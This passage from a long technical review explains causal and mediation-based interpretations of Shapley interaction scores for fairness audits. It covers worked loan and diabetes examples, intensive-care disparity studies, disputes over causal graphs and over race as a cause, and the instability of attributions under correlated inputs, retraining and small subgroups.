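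Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, show how Shapley values can miss a causal effect when no causal graph is specified. In their example, two independent inputs, W₁ and W₂, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model's output is W₂. Shapley values assign zero to W₁ under either value function. But suppose W₂ is the product of W₁ and an independent, unrecorded variable that is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. The recorded data would look the same, but changing W₁ would reverse the sign of W₂, and therefore of the output, for every person.

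### Direct and indirect effects

Return to the loan example, and suppose that the formula 0.10 + 0.05g + 0.20d + 0.15gd gives people's true risk of default, not just a model's output. The graph has three arrows: from group membership to debts, from debts to default, and from group membership straight to default. Write Y(g, d) for the risk a person would face with group g and debts d, and D(g) for the debts the person would have as a member of group g. Averaged over people,

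natural direct effect = Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))

The direct effect changes the group and keeps debts as they would be in group 0. The indirect effect changes only the debts. Both are 0.08 here, but the total effect, Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0)), is 0.22. The other 0.06 is the interaction between the two routes:

interaction = Y(1, D(1)) − Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(1)) + Y(0, D(0))

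These three numbers are also the average Shapley-Taylor components when group 0 is the background sample. They can be interpreted causally in this way only if the causal graph is correct.

Researchers often include the interaction in the indirect effect, which then becomes 0.14. As Plečko (2024) explains in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, Pearl's version of this convention takes the direct effect of a change from group 0 to group 1 and subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change, a feature critics have found odd. Without an interaction, the direction of the change would make no difference.

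### The assumptions behind the numbers

Nobody can observe Y(1, D(0)), the risk of a person who belongs to group 1 but has the debts they would have had in group 0. An auditor has to work it out from other people, which takes four assumptions. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality with Black and White Race*, a study of Louisiana's industrial corridor, lists them, following VanderWeele. In loan terms, the auditor must have accounted for every common cause of

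- group membership and default,
- debts and default,
- group membership and debts,

and no common cause of debts and default may itself be an effect of group membership. If all this holds, and there are no common causes to adjust for,

average of Y(1, D(0)) = the sum, over debt levels, of (average risk in group 1 at that level) × (share of group 0 at that level)

This gives 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.22. If there are common causes, such as age, the auditor calculates this separately at each age and averages the results.

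The second assumption can fail even in a randomised trial because, as Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* points out, a trial usually randomises the exposure but not the intermediate variable. The Louisiana study reports that it met the first three assumptions by checking for significant associations among the exposure, the possible mediators and the outcome, but such checks cannot detect an unmeasured common cause.

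For race and sex, the fourth assumption is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose that group membership affects schooling, and schooling affects both debts and default. If the auditor ignores schooling, the analysis attributes some of its effect to debts. If the auditor adjusts for schooling as for any other common cause, the adjustment removes part of the effect of group membership on default. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* describes a real case in dementia research. A gene variant, APOE-ε4, is associated with both inflammation, the proposed mediator, and dementia, and Black participants of African ancestry were more likely to carry it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a "randomized analog", which assigns each person a mediator value drawn at random from the values in a group instead of the value that same person would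 have had.

### VanderWeele's four-way decomposition

An interaction can contribute to a total effect even if the exposure does not change the mediator. Some members of group 0 have high debts anyway, and if they became members of group 1, those debts would start to count for more. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition separates this from the interaction that arises because the exposure changes the mediator. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for yes-or-no variables. Here Δ stands for Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), which is 0.15 in the loan example:

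| Part | Works through | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | neither | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 0.05 |
| Reference interaction | interaction only | Δ × D(0) | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Mediated interaction | both | Δ × {D(1) − D(0)} | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| Pure indirect effect | mediation only | {Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)} × {D(1) − D(0)} | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies the distinction to smoking and the width of venules (small veins). The reference interaction is between smoking and the width the venules would have without smoking, while the mediated interaction is between smoking and the widening it causes.

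The first two parts add up to the natural direct effect, 0.08, and the last two to the larger version of the indirect effect, 0.14. The Shapley-Taylor component for g is also 0.08, so the index combines the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. An auditor might want to separate them, since 0.03 of the direct effect would disappear if nobody in group 0 had high debts. But the split depends on which debt level is the reference, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls that choice arbitrary. If the reference is high debts instead of low debts, the controlled direct effect is 0.20 and the reference interaction is −0.12.

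The decomposition does not cover effect modification because, according to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, effect modifiers need not have any causal effect on the outcome. The age pattern in the Bank of England trial would therefore be outside its scope unless somebody showed that age itself is a cause.

### Splitting an observed gap

Mediation analysis explains what would happen if the same people changed groups. An auditor starts from a gap between different people, who may also differ in ways that group membership did not cause. Plečko's variation analysis adds a part for these differences. Its graph sorts variables into four kinds: the group, the outcome, the mediators that the group affects, and confounders, such as age, that are associated with the group but are not its effects. The confounded part of the gap is

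(average of Y(0, D(0)) among people in group 1) − (average of Y(0, D(0)) among people in group 0)

Both averages suppose that everyone belongs to group 0, so any difference must come from the confounders.

Suppose that being under 30 adds 0.08 to the risk of default, that half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are under 30, and that age is unrelated to debts within each group. The confounded part is then 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, and the observed gap is 0.24:

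0.24 = 0.08 (direct) + 0.08 (indirect) + 0.06 (direct-indirect interaction) + 0.02 (confounded)

A fifth term measures interaction between the confounders and the group's total effect, but it is zero here. If youth raised the risk only in group 1, the confounded part would be zero and the fifth term would be 0.02. Plečko also derives a seven-term version that splits the fifth term into three.

An interaction between routes differs from an interaction between variables. If high debts were equally common in both groups, there would be no indirect route for the direct one to interact with, so the interaction between routes would be zero even though the formula still contained the interaction between variables, 0.15gd.

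Plečko then tests whether each interaction differs from zero and drops those that don't differ significantly. This keeps the account short, but with a small sample the test could easily miss the 0.06 in the example, and the remaining parts would then add up to less than the gap. Plečko acknowledges that interactions of opposite sign in different subgroups can also cancel out.

In tests for five kinds of interaction on each of ten public datasets, 10 of the 50 results were significant at the 5% level. About two or three would be expected by chance alone, and only three remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The COMPAS data had none. Interactions between routes may therefore be fairly rare, though Plečko notes that more detailed tests would have had more power.

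### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, used this framework to compare death rates in intensive care. Their Australian data cover 1,035,890 admissions to 181 hospitals, 38,736 of them of Indigenous patients. Their American data come from one Boston hospital and cover 38,844 patients, of whom 4,640 were African-American and the rest White. Age, sex and, in Australia only, socioeconomic status are the confounders. Chronic health, the reason for admission and the severity of illness are the mediators. The table gives the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points:

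| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The components of the gap in death rates have the same signs in both countries, although the total gaps have opposite signs and comparing averages would suggest opposite problems. Minority patients were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also arrived with worse chronic health and more often as emergencies, which raised it. A table of components for a model of these deaths could also list age and severity, but the auditor would need the causal graph to classify age as "confounded" and severity as "indirect".

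The direct effect is surprising because minority patients were more likely to survive than other patients with the same recorded characteristics. Plečko and colleagues doubt that the reason is biological, since the two minorities have very different ancestry and the effect appeared for medical admissions in particular. They suspect that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with conditions that a family doctor would have treated earlier. The minority patients in the data would then be less ill than their records suggest. Population figures for Australia fit this explanation. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery.

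If that is right, the direct effect comes largely from who gets into the data, and a graph without a node for admission cannot represent that selection. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through any mediator in the graph. The study also found significant interactions between routes in both countries. The three parts in the table add up to the whole gap, so one or more of them must include these interactions.

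### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values can use a graph too. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function:

F(S) = average output if somebody set the inputs in S to the applicant's values in the real world

The causal rule differs from the marginal rule because setting one input can change others. If income affects debts, setting a person's income also changes the debts that the model receives. The causal rule also differs from the conditional rule because setting an input does not change its causes.

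The user must supply a rough causal order, such as "season comes before weather", and data for estimating how the inputs depend on one another. For inputs that share a place in the order, the user must also say whether they affect one another or have a common cause. Each resulting value is the input's total effect on the prediction, which the method can divide into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs.

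Heskes and colleagues show how much the causal order matters with a model that uses only the second of two correlated inputs, f = βx₂. Both inputs have mean zero, and the expected value of the second given the first is αx₁. Four causal graphs could have produced the same data. If the first input affects the second, or each affects the other, the first input's Shapley attribution is αβx₁/2, all of it indirect. If the second affects the first, or both have a common cause, the first input's attribution is zero.

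Another example is a model that predicts bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 hires. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of them to the season, because 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

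Heskes and colleagues calculate one value per input and none for pairs. Their value function can also be used in the Shapley-Taylor formula, but the pair components would then mean something different. In the example where the first input affects the second, F is αβx₁ when only the first is known, and βx₂ when the second or both are known. The pair's component is therefore −αβx₁, which measures an overlap between a cause and its effect, since the model ignores the first input and has no interaction between the two.

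### Path-wise Shapley effects

In *PWSHAP*, Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023) focus on a single yes-or-no variable, such as a medical treatment or a protected trait. In their motivating example, sex may affect university admission through the choice of department, which they treat as fair, and through an admissions officer's prejudice, which is unfair. A single score for sex would combine the two effects.

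The user supplies a full graph, in which the chosen variable must be a cause of the outcome, directly or through other variables. The graph must also fit the data, in the sense that variables it implies to be independent really are. With the conditional value function, the method then calculates differences of the form

effect given S = F(S known, variable = 1) − F(S known, variable = 0)

In the loan example, this difference is the subgroup gap of 0.22 when nothing else is known. When debts are known, it is 0.20 for a person with high debts and 0.05 for a person without high debts. The method compares such differences for suitable sets S to assign effects to particular paths through the graph. These effects are local to a person with given characteristics, and they describe the world only if the model is accurate and the usual assumptions about confounding hold.

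If the chosen variable is randomised, the method also measures effect modification, which Ter-Minassian and colleagues say causal Shapley values fail to do. This makes it the closest of these methods to Joseph's treatment function. But it handles only interactions with that variable, so an auditor interested in how debts and irregular income interact would need a different method.

Gao and Zhao measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input and each combination of inputs, while allowing inputs to affect one another as the graph specifies. However, the data generally determine only a range for each of these amounts. To get a single number, the user has to add an assumption about how each person's possible outcomes are related to one another.

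### A score with a misleading sign

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from inputs that are effects of the thing being predicted. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

In the simulated population, 15% of people have diabetes, independent of their carbohydrate intake. Intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

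Consider a patient who ate 100 grams and has a reading of 140. The formula implies these probabilities of diabetes:

| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| neither | 15% |
| carbohydrates | 15% |
| glucose | 61% |
| both | 2% |

The glucose reading looks alarming until the doctor learns that a large breakfast explains it. For a patient with the same reading who ate only 60 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes would be 93%. The Shapley value for carbohydrates is the average of 0 and 0.02 − 0.61, or about −0.30, and for glucose it is +0.17. Someone who read these scores as causal effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

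Glucose is a collider here, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Two causes of a collider can be independent in the population and still be associated among people with the same value of it. Martin and Haufe therefore change how the other inputs enter the calculation. The contribution of an input i, when the inputs in S provide the context, becomes

(probability given i, if somebody set S) − (probability if somebody set S)

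If somebody forced the glucose reading to 140, say with an injection, neither the reading nor the breakfast would be evidence about diabetes, so carbohydrates receive zero. Glucose keeps its +0.17 because nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting breakfast is the same as observing it.

In a second simulation, the patient has fasted, and the inputs are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley value is negative. Two thirds of the weight in that value falls on cases where at least one of the blood measures is already known, and both measures are colliders. The cc-Shapley value is positive. In real data on eight proteins with a known causal graph, the protein PKC showed a similar but weaker contrast between the two values.

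The user has to supply a graph that includes the target, and there must be no hidden common causes. The method fits two models for every input and every context, so it is practical only for a few inputs. The output measures how informative an input is about the target, excluding the false associations that colliders create. Glucose gets a score without causing diabetes, so the score is not quite the input's effect on the target.

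The scores also do not add up to the change in a prediction. In the breakfast example they sum to +0.17, although the probability fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so an auditor could not use them to divide a subgroup gap. They also have no natural component for a pair of inputs. An ordinary discrete derivative is the same whichever input comes second, but here knowing the breakfast changes glucose's contribution by −0.59, while setting the glucose does not change the breakfast's contribution. Martin and Haufe show that joint effects can contribute to the scores of single inputs. Their example, in which the target is the product of two inputs and neither is informative alone, works if the inputs are −1 or +1, but not with the values of 0 and 1 that they give.

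Causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score in the breakfast example. Martin and Haufe count this as a failure, which seems too harsh. Causal Shapley values explain a model's output, and an accurate model should lower its estimate when the recorded breakfast gets bigger. The negative score is misleading only if the reader takes it as a statement about diabetes.

### Disputed, incomplete and learned graphs

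All of this depends on the causal graph, and informed people draw different ones. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* discusses whether socioeconomic position is a confounder or a mediator. Position at birth may be a confounder, because earlier history shaped both it and a person's racial category. Position in adulthood, which studies measure more often, looks more like a mediator. Others object to treating position at birth as a confounder, arguing that in a racially stratified society everything measured about a person comes after race.

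Even one researcher can draw two different causal graphs for the same patients. In the 2024 paper on interaction tests, Plečko treated the Boston patients' other illnesses as confounders. In the later study of intensive care, chronic health is a mediator. The interaction between direct and indirect routes was significant only in the second analysis. Some other variables also changed between the analyses, so the new role of chronic illness may not fully explain the different results.

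Defenders of graphs can reply that people disagree about causes whether or not anyone draws a graph. Anyone who says that debts "explain" a gap in default rates has already made assumptions about schooling, age and family wealth, and a graph lets critics see them. An auditor can also repeat the analysis under each plausible graph and report which conclusions hold throughout. Repeating the analysis works well when critics dispute the arrows, but less well when variables are missing, because redrawing the graph can't supply data on family wealth that the lender never collected.

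Some methods try to learn the graph from data instead. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection when a statistical test finds the two independent, given some of the others. The algorithm often cannot determine the direction of the remaining connections, and its standard form assumes that there are no hidden common causes. *Causal SHAP* then multiplies each input's score by the estimated strength of its effect on the target and rescales the results so that they add up. An input with no path to the target in the learned graph gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. This would be a serious flaw in an audit, because a lender could penalise a postcode that has no effect on default and the method would give the postcode a score of zero.

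Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, train a neural network on simulated datasets with known true effects and use it to estimate the effect of changing each variable in a new table. On new simulations from the linear family, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, but this fell to 0.74 when linear systems had hidden common causes. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that in a linear system with normally distributed noise, the data generally cannot determine the direction of an arrow. The best possible estimate is then an average over all the graphs that fit the data, weighted by how common they were in the training simulations. In such cases, an auditor would rely on the designers' choice of simulations instead of an expert's graph. FADO also gives one effect per variable and none for pairs.

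### Whether race or sex can be a cause

A more basic objection concerns the first arrow in the loan example, from group membership to everything else. The law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu deny that race or sex is a separable cause that one could switch while holding the rest of a person's life fixed. They argue that many of the traits a graph treats as effects of race or sex are part of what the category is in a given society. If being a member of group 1 partly consists in having had less access to credit and wealth, then asking about membership "with debts held fixed" describes a different and perhaps incoherent social position instead of isolating a cause. Better data would not resolve this objection to the graph's division of a person into a trait and its consequences.

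One response is to treat the perceived signal of group membership as the cause. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that many authors consider race and ethnicity too poorly defined to treat as an intervention, but that an experimenter can change the race stated on a job application or shown to a doctor in a fictitious case. The résumé tests of language models use the same approach. This gives the direct effect a clear meaning wherever a decision-maker sees the signal. It helps little when a lender's model never receives such a signal, or in explaining why two groups have different debts.

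VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, propose a different reading of the race coefficient. If a regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, then under certain conditions the coefficient is the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of that status. In their reply to critics, *Rejoinder* (2014), they stress that this reading does not require anybody to imagine intervening on race itself. They also discuss a stronger reading, in which the "effect of race" is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context, but they recognise that it requires treating all of these as things one could change and controlling adequately for confounding.

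In the loan example without age, giving group 1 the debts of group 0 would remove 0.14 of the gap and leave 0.08. These equal the indirect effect (in its larger version) and the direct effect, but here they describe what would happen if debts changed. The auditor still has to assume that changing a person's debts would change their risk by the amount estimated from the comparison within group 1, which is hard to establish. But the auditor doesn't have to say what it would mean to change a person's group, and a lender or government could at least try to reduce debts.

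Kohler-Hausmann and Hu could accept this calculation, because it uses group membership to describe people and not as a variable to intervene on. It does not show whether the remaining 0.08 is discrimination, which depends on what else differs between the groups at equal debts and which of those differences a lender may fairly consider.

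## Whether the scores hold under correlated inputs, retraining and small subgroups

However an interaction score is interpreted, it should come out roughly the same when someone repeats the calculation, but the kind of repetition depends on the claim. If the claim is about one program, a second audit of that program should give the same answer. If the claim is about causal channels or a causal graph, a model trained on another sample from the same population should also give a similar score, because the claim is about the world and not about one training run.

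### Two near-copies in a loan file

Suppose each loan file contains two yes-or-no records of whether the applicant has high debts, one from the applicant's bank and one from a credit bureau. Each record shows high debts for half of all applicants. The two records agree for 98% of applicants, while 1% have high debts only in the bank's record and 1% only in the bureau's.

Three lenders start from a predicted risk of 0.10 and add 0.40 for high debts. The first looks only at the bank's record, the second requires both records to show high debts, and the third requires either. Any two of these models give the same output for at least 98% of real applicants. For an applicant with high debts in both records, the components at k = 2 are:

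| Model | Value function | Bank | Bureau | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank only | marginal | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | marginal | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| Either | marginal | 0.196 | 0.196 | −0.196 |
| Bank only | conditional | 0.200 | 0.192 | −0.192 |
| Both | conditional | 0.196 | 0.196 | −0.188 |
| Either | conditional | 0.196 | 0.196 | −0.196 |

When only one record is known, half of the marginal rule's queries are for applicants with high debts in only one record, although such applicants are 2% of the total. The pair's component depends almost entirely on the model's output for these rare cases.

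The conditional rule gives the rare files little weight, so the three models get nearly the same scores. But as in the postcode example, it also assigns credit to an input that the first model ignores, and a nonzero interaction score to two records that don't interact in that model. That score, −0.192, measures the overlap between the records.

The same problem affects subgroup gaps. Suppose the two records always match, and 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have high debts. The gap between the groups is then 0.16 for all three lenders. With group 0 as the background sample, the average marginal component for the pair is 0 for the first lender, +0.224 for the second and −0.224 for the third, even though all three lenders treat any given real applicant the same way.

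Each marginal result still correctly describes its program. Someone whose bureau record wrongly shows high debts gets 0.10 from the first two lenders and 0.50 from the third, which matters a lot to that person. But the training data contain few such people, so a model's prediction for them probably depends more on the learning algorithm than on evidence about default.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

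Chen and colleagues argue that neither the marginal nor the conditional value function is right in general. Their loan experiment favoured the marginal one. In another experiment, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that keeps only a few inputs, and ranked the genes by average absolute score. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

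A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated set and drop the others, which then have marginal scores of zero. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would still want to see the dropped genes. Chen and colleagues got a benefit similar to the conditional rule's while using marginal scores, by switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated inputs. So a better choice of model can partly replace the conditional rule.

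Opinions also differ in finance. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores for risk management because the marginal rule produces unrealistic files. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) also note in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* that marginal scores can hide a model's dependence on sensitive traits.

The conditional and marginal rules estimate different quantities, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026). In one of the paper's simulations, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused input, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The overall importance of x₂, measured by how much it helps to predict the model's output, is 1.28 under the conditional rule and 0 under the marginal rule.

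These arguments are about single inputs, and they don't carry over well to pairs. Suppose an outcome really is x₁ + x₂, with no interaction, and both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. An accurate model's conditional component for the pair is

−ρ × (x₁ + x₂)

With ρ = 0.9 and both inputs at 1, the conditional rule gives single components of 1.9 each and a pair component of −1.8. Neither the model nor the world contains an interaction, so the conditional rule is a poor guide to interactions even for someone who cares only about the data. It is more useful as a warning of redundancy. If the pair components differ greatly under the two rules, the inputs are probably correlated.

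One solution is to treat near-copies as a single player. The two debt records together then score 0.200, 0.204 and 0.196 for the three lenders, under either rule. But the auditor can no longer say which record matters or how the model combines them.

### The Attribution Impossibility

A lender that retrains its model may get different scores from the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of inputs by importance. They define three properties of a ranking:

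- faithful: it places input j above input k whenever the model's scores do
- stable: it is the same for every model that the training process can produce
- complete: it decides the order of every pair of inputs

Their theorem assumes that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, some possible model scores j higher and another scores k higher. They call this the Rashomon property. When it holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for the model that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model. They also checked the proof by computer.

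The argument therefore depends on whether such opposing models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must if the two inputs are interchangeable in the population and training is random and has no built-in preference between inputs. Swapping the inputs then turns any model into an equally likely one with the two scores exchanged.

Correlation alone is not enough, as their experiments show. They simulated outcomes that depend on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and trained 20 gradient-boosted models for each setting. The two effects averaged 1, so a difference of 0.2 means effects of 1.1 and 0.9. The flip rate is the share of pairs of models that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. The paper contains two sets of results for this correlation:

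| Difference between the effects | Flip rate, broad grid | Flip rate, finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In both sets, equally important inputs change places about half the time, and inputs that differ greatly in importance never do. For differences in between, the two sets contradict each other. Chance is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because a flip rate of 48% means that 13 models ordered the inputs one way and 7 the other, while a rate of zero means that all 20 agreed. An auditor should not rely on either set for a threshold.

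Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, again with 20 models each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs had a flip rate above 10%. They call this a lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But pairs with lower true rates sometimes exceed 10% by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a dataset with hundreds of pairs, so the 68% could be too high or too low. On a set of 32,581 real loans, three pairs of inputs were correlated, one of them at 0.86, but none was unstable, because the inputs in each pair differed clearly in importance.

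A ranking can also flip when the scores barely change. Under the conditional rule, the lender that uses only the bank's record has scores of 0.200 for the bank's record and 0.192 for the bureau's. If it used only the bureau's record, the scores would be 0.192 and 0.200. Under the marginal rule, the same switch changes the scores from 0.200 and 0 to 0 and 0.200. Both are reversals under the theorem, but only the second would change what a sensible auditor reports. Reporting the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks avoids much of this problem.

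### Whether the theorem reaches interactions

Caraker and colleagues define their scores and rankings only for single inputs. Their proof would work for any list of items, including Shapley-Taylor components, but someone would first have to show that retrained models rank two components in opposite orders.

The swapping argument works for some pairs. If the two debt records are interchangeable, swapping them turns the component for "bank and income" into the component for "bureau and income", so those two components can change places after retraining. But swapping the debt records doesn't change the component for the pair they form, so the argument gives no reason to distrust it. The three lenders above do give a reason, because that component can be positive, negative or zero in models that agree about nearly everyone. A ranking by absolute size also hides a change of sign, which in an audit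 can change the finding from "widens the gap" to "narrows the gap".

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) tests interactions directly. Its method, LENS, trains two models with the same algorithm on separate data. For each pair of inputs, it sets both to a grid of values, averages the predictions over real people's values for the other inputs, and subtracts each input's separate effect, which leaves a table of the interaction. LENS then calculates how much of the first model's table reappears in the second model's.

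On French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between a vehicle's age and the region ranked fifth among all pairs, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Auditing only the first model would not have revealed this difference. About 179,000 policies were set aside for the comparison, so a tiny sample does not explain the failure.

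Gao and Sun point out that a fitted model shows some interaction for nearly every pair of features, because it also fits noise. So they keep a pair only if the reproduced part exceeds a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the spread of the predictions. Without a minimum size, two models that shared the same negligible pattern would pass with nearly 100% agreement.

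Gao and Sun's table is closely related to the marginal pair component, but it is not the same quantity. Passing the test also does not show that an interaction exists in the world. If an algorithm always assigns an effect to the wrong one of two correlated pairs, both models will repeat the mistake. Gao and Sun deliberately count such an interaction as real for the model.

### One fixed model or a training process

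Two auditors who query the same deployed model with the same value function and background sample will get the same scores, apart from any randomness in the calculation. Caraker and colleagues call audits that use Shapley values to look for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable under collinearity", which is too strong for a deployed model. They recognise that their theorem describes the set of possible models rather than a single one.

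One of their experiments separates variation due to the background sample from variation due to retraining. They trained neural networks on breast-cancer data with 435 pairs of inputs and counted a pair as unstable if the two inputs changed order more than 10% of the time. With one fixed network and 20 different background samples of 50 people, 11% of the pairs were unstable. With samples of 200, 4% were unstable. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, 87% were unstable.

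The retraining figures can also include variation from using different test sets. In boosted trees trained on the same data, 37% of pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set, compared with 23% when all the models shared one.

In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income inputs and 25 retrained models, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the refusal from at least one of the models. But a lender uses only one model to decide an application, and the reason given can be correct for that model. The instability is a problem for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender's way of building models tends to rely on a proxy, or for a researcher who wants to learn about loan default.

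For those purposes, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the absolute Shapley values of at least 25 models. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), finds that training models with different random seeds and averaging largely removes the instability in linear problems. In boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so whichever of several near-identical features is used first accounts for most of the signal they share. Averaging across models reduces this imbalance.

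On the breast-cancer data, the flip rate for the least stable pair fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is weak evidence of stability because there were only 50 models, which left no second average of 50 to compare with the first.

Averaging across models is riskier for interactions because their signs can differ. The "both" and "either" lenders have pair components of 0.196 and −0.196, which average to zero, a value that describes neither program. A range would be less misleading, and *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report one across all models of similar accuracy. Such ranges can be wide. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), ten models with almost the same accuracy ranked one input anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20. *Practical Attribution Guidance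 for Rashomon Sets* (2024) extends this approach to pairs, using an interaction score that compares the accuracy lost by disturbing two inputs at once with the losses from disturbing each alone.

### Sampling error in small subgroups

Interactions are also harder to estimate than simple differences. Suppose N people fall into two equal groups, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

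√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

An interaction contrast compares four averages, such as those for women and men with and without high debts. With N/4 people in each cell, its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the simple difference, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half the size of the simple difference, detecting it equally well takes 16 times as many.

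Unequal cell sizes increase the standard error. With 2,000 people in cells of 900, 700, 300 and 100, it is about 40% larger than with equal cells, and the smallest cell, with 5% of the people, contributes 63% of the variance. Adding 1,000 people to the largest cell would reduce the standard error by only 2%, whereas adding 100 to the smallest would reduce it by 17%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore recruit from the smallest cell.

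How much this matters depends on whether the auditor averages model outputs or actual outcomes. In the loan model that uses group membership and high debts, four queries give the exact interaction of 0.15. If the auditor instead estimates it from actual defaults, with 500 borrowers in each cell, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.22. The estimate is noisy because a borrower with a 30% risk either defaults or does not. This noise affects any regression on outcomes, including a Shapley regression, but not queries to a fixed model.

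Audits of a fixed model still have some sampling error, because the people in the audit may not be typical of their groups. In that example, the pair's average component of 0.06 depends on each group's share of people with high debts. With 100 people from each group, the 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.08. A sample this small can therefore support a statement about the lender's model and still be nearly useless for finding the same interaction in repayments.

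### Confidence intervals and shrinkage

Two methods from 2026 provide confidence intervals for the importance of single inputs. One is Whitehouse and colleagues' correction for average absolute and squared Shapley values. The usual theory does not hold at zero for the absolute value, which has a kink there, so they replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

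The method fails when one input is an exact copy of another, as with the postcode, and is less reliable for near-copies. In the example of the two debt records, independent draws would produce each kind of mismatched file 25% of the time instead of 1%. The theory allows ratios this large, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few unusual people.

Gnasso's intervals are for importance under the conditional rule. In simulations with 500 people and independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data did not fix the problem, because the estimated standard errors stayed too small. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends a single score for the correlated inputs, or bootstrap standard errors.

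Neither method covers interaction components. For a fixed model, this may not be a serious obstacle. A component's average in a subgroup is an ordinary signed mean, which is smooth, so an auditor can bootstrap by resampling the people in both groups. An audit with many components also needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

Shrinkage is another way to handle small subgroups. It pulls each subgroup's estimate towards an overall average, and pulls harder when the subgroup is small. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use the formula

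adjusted estimate = w × (subgroup's average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n/(n + λ)

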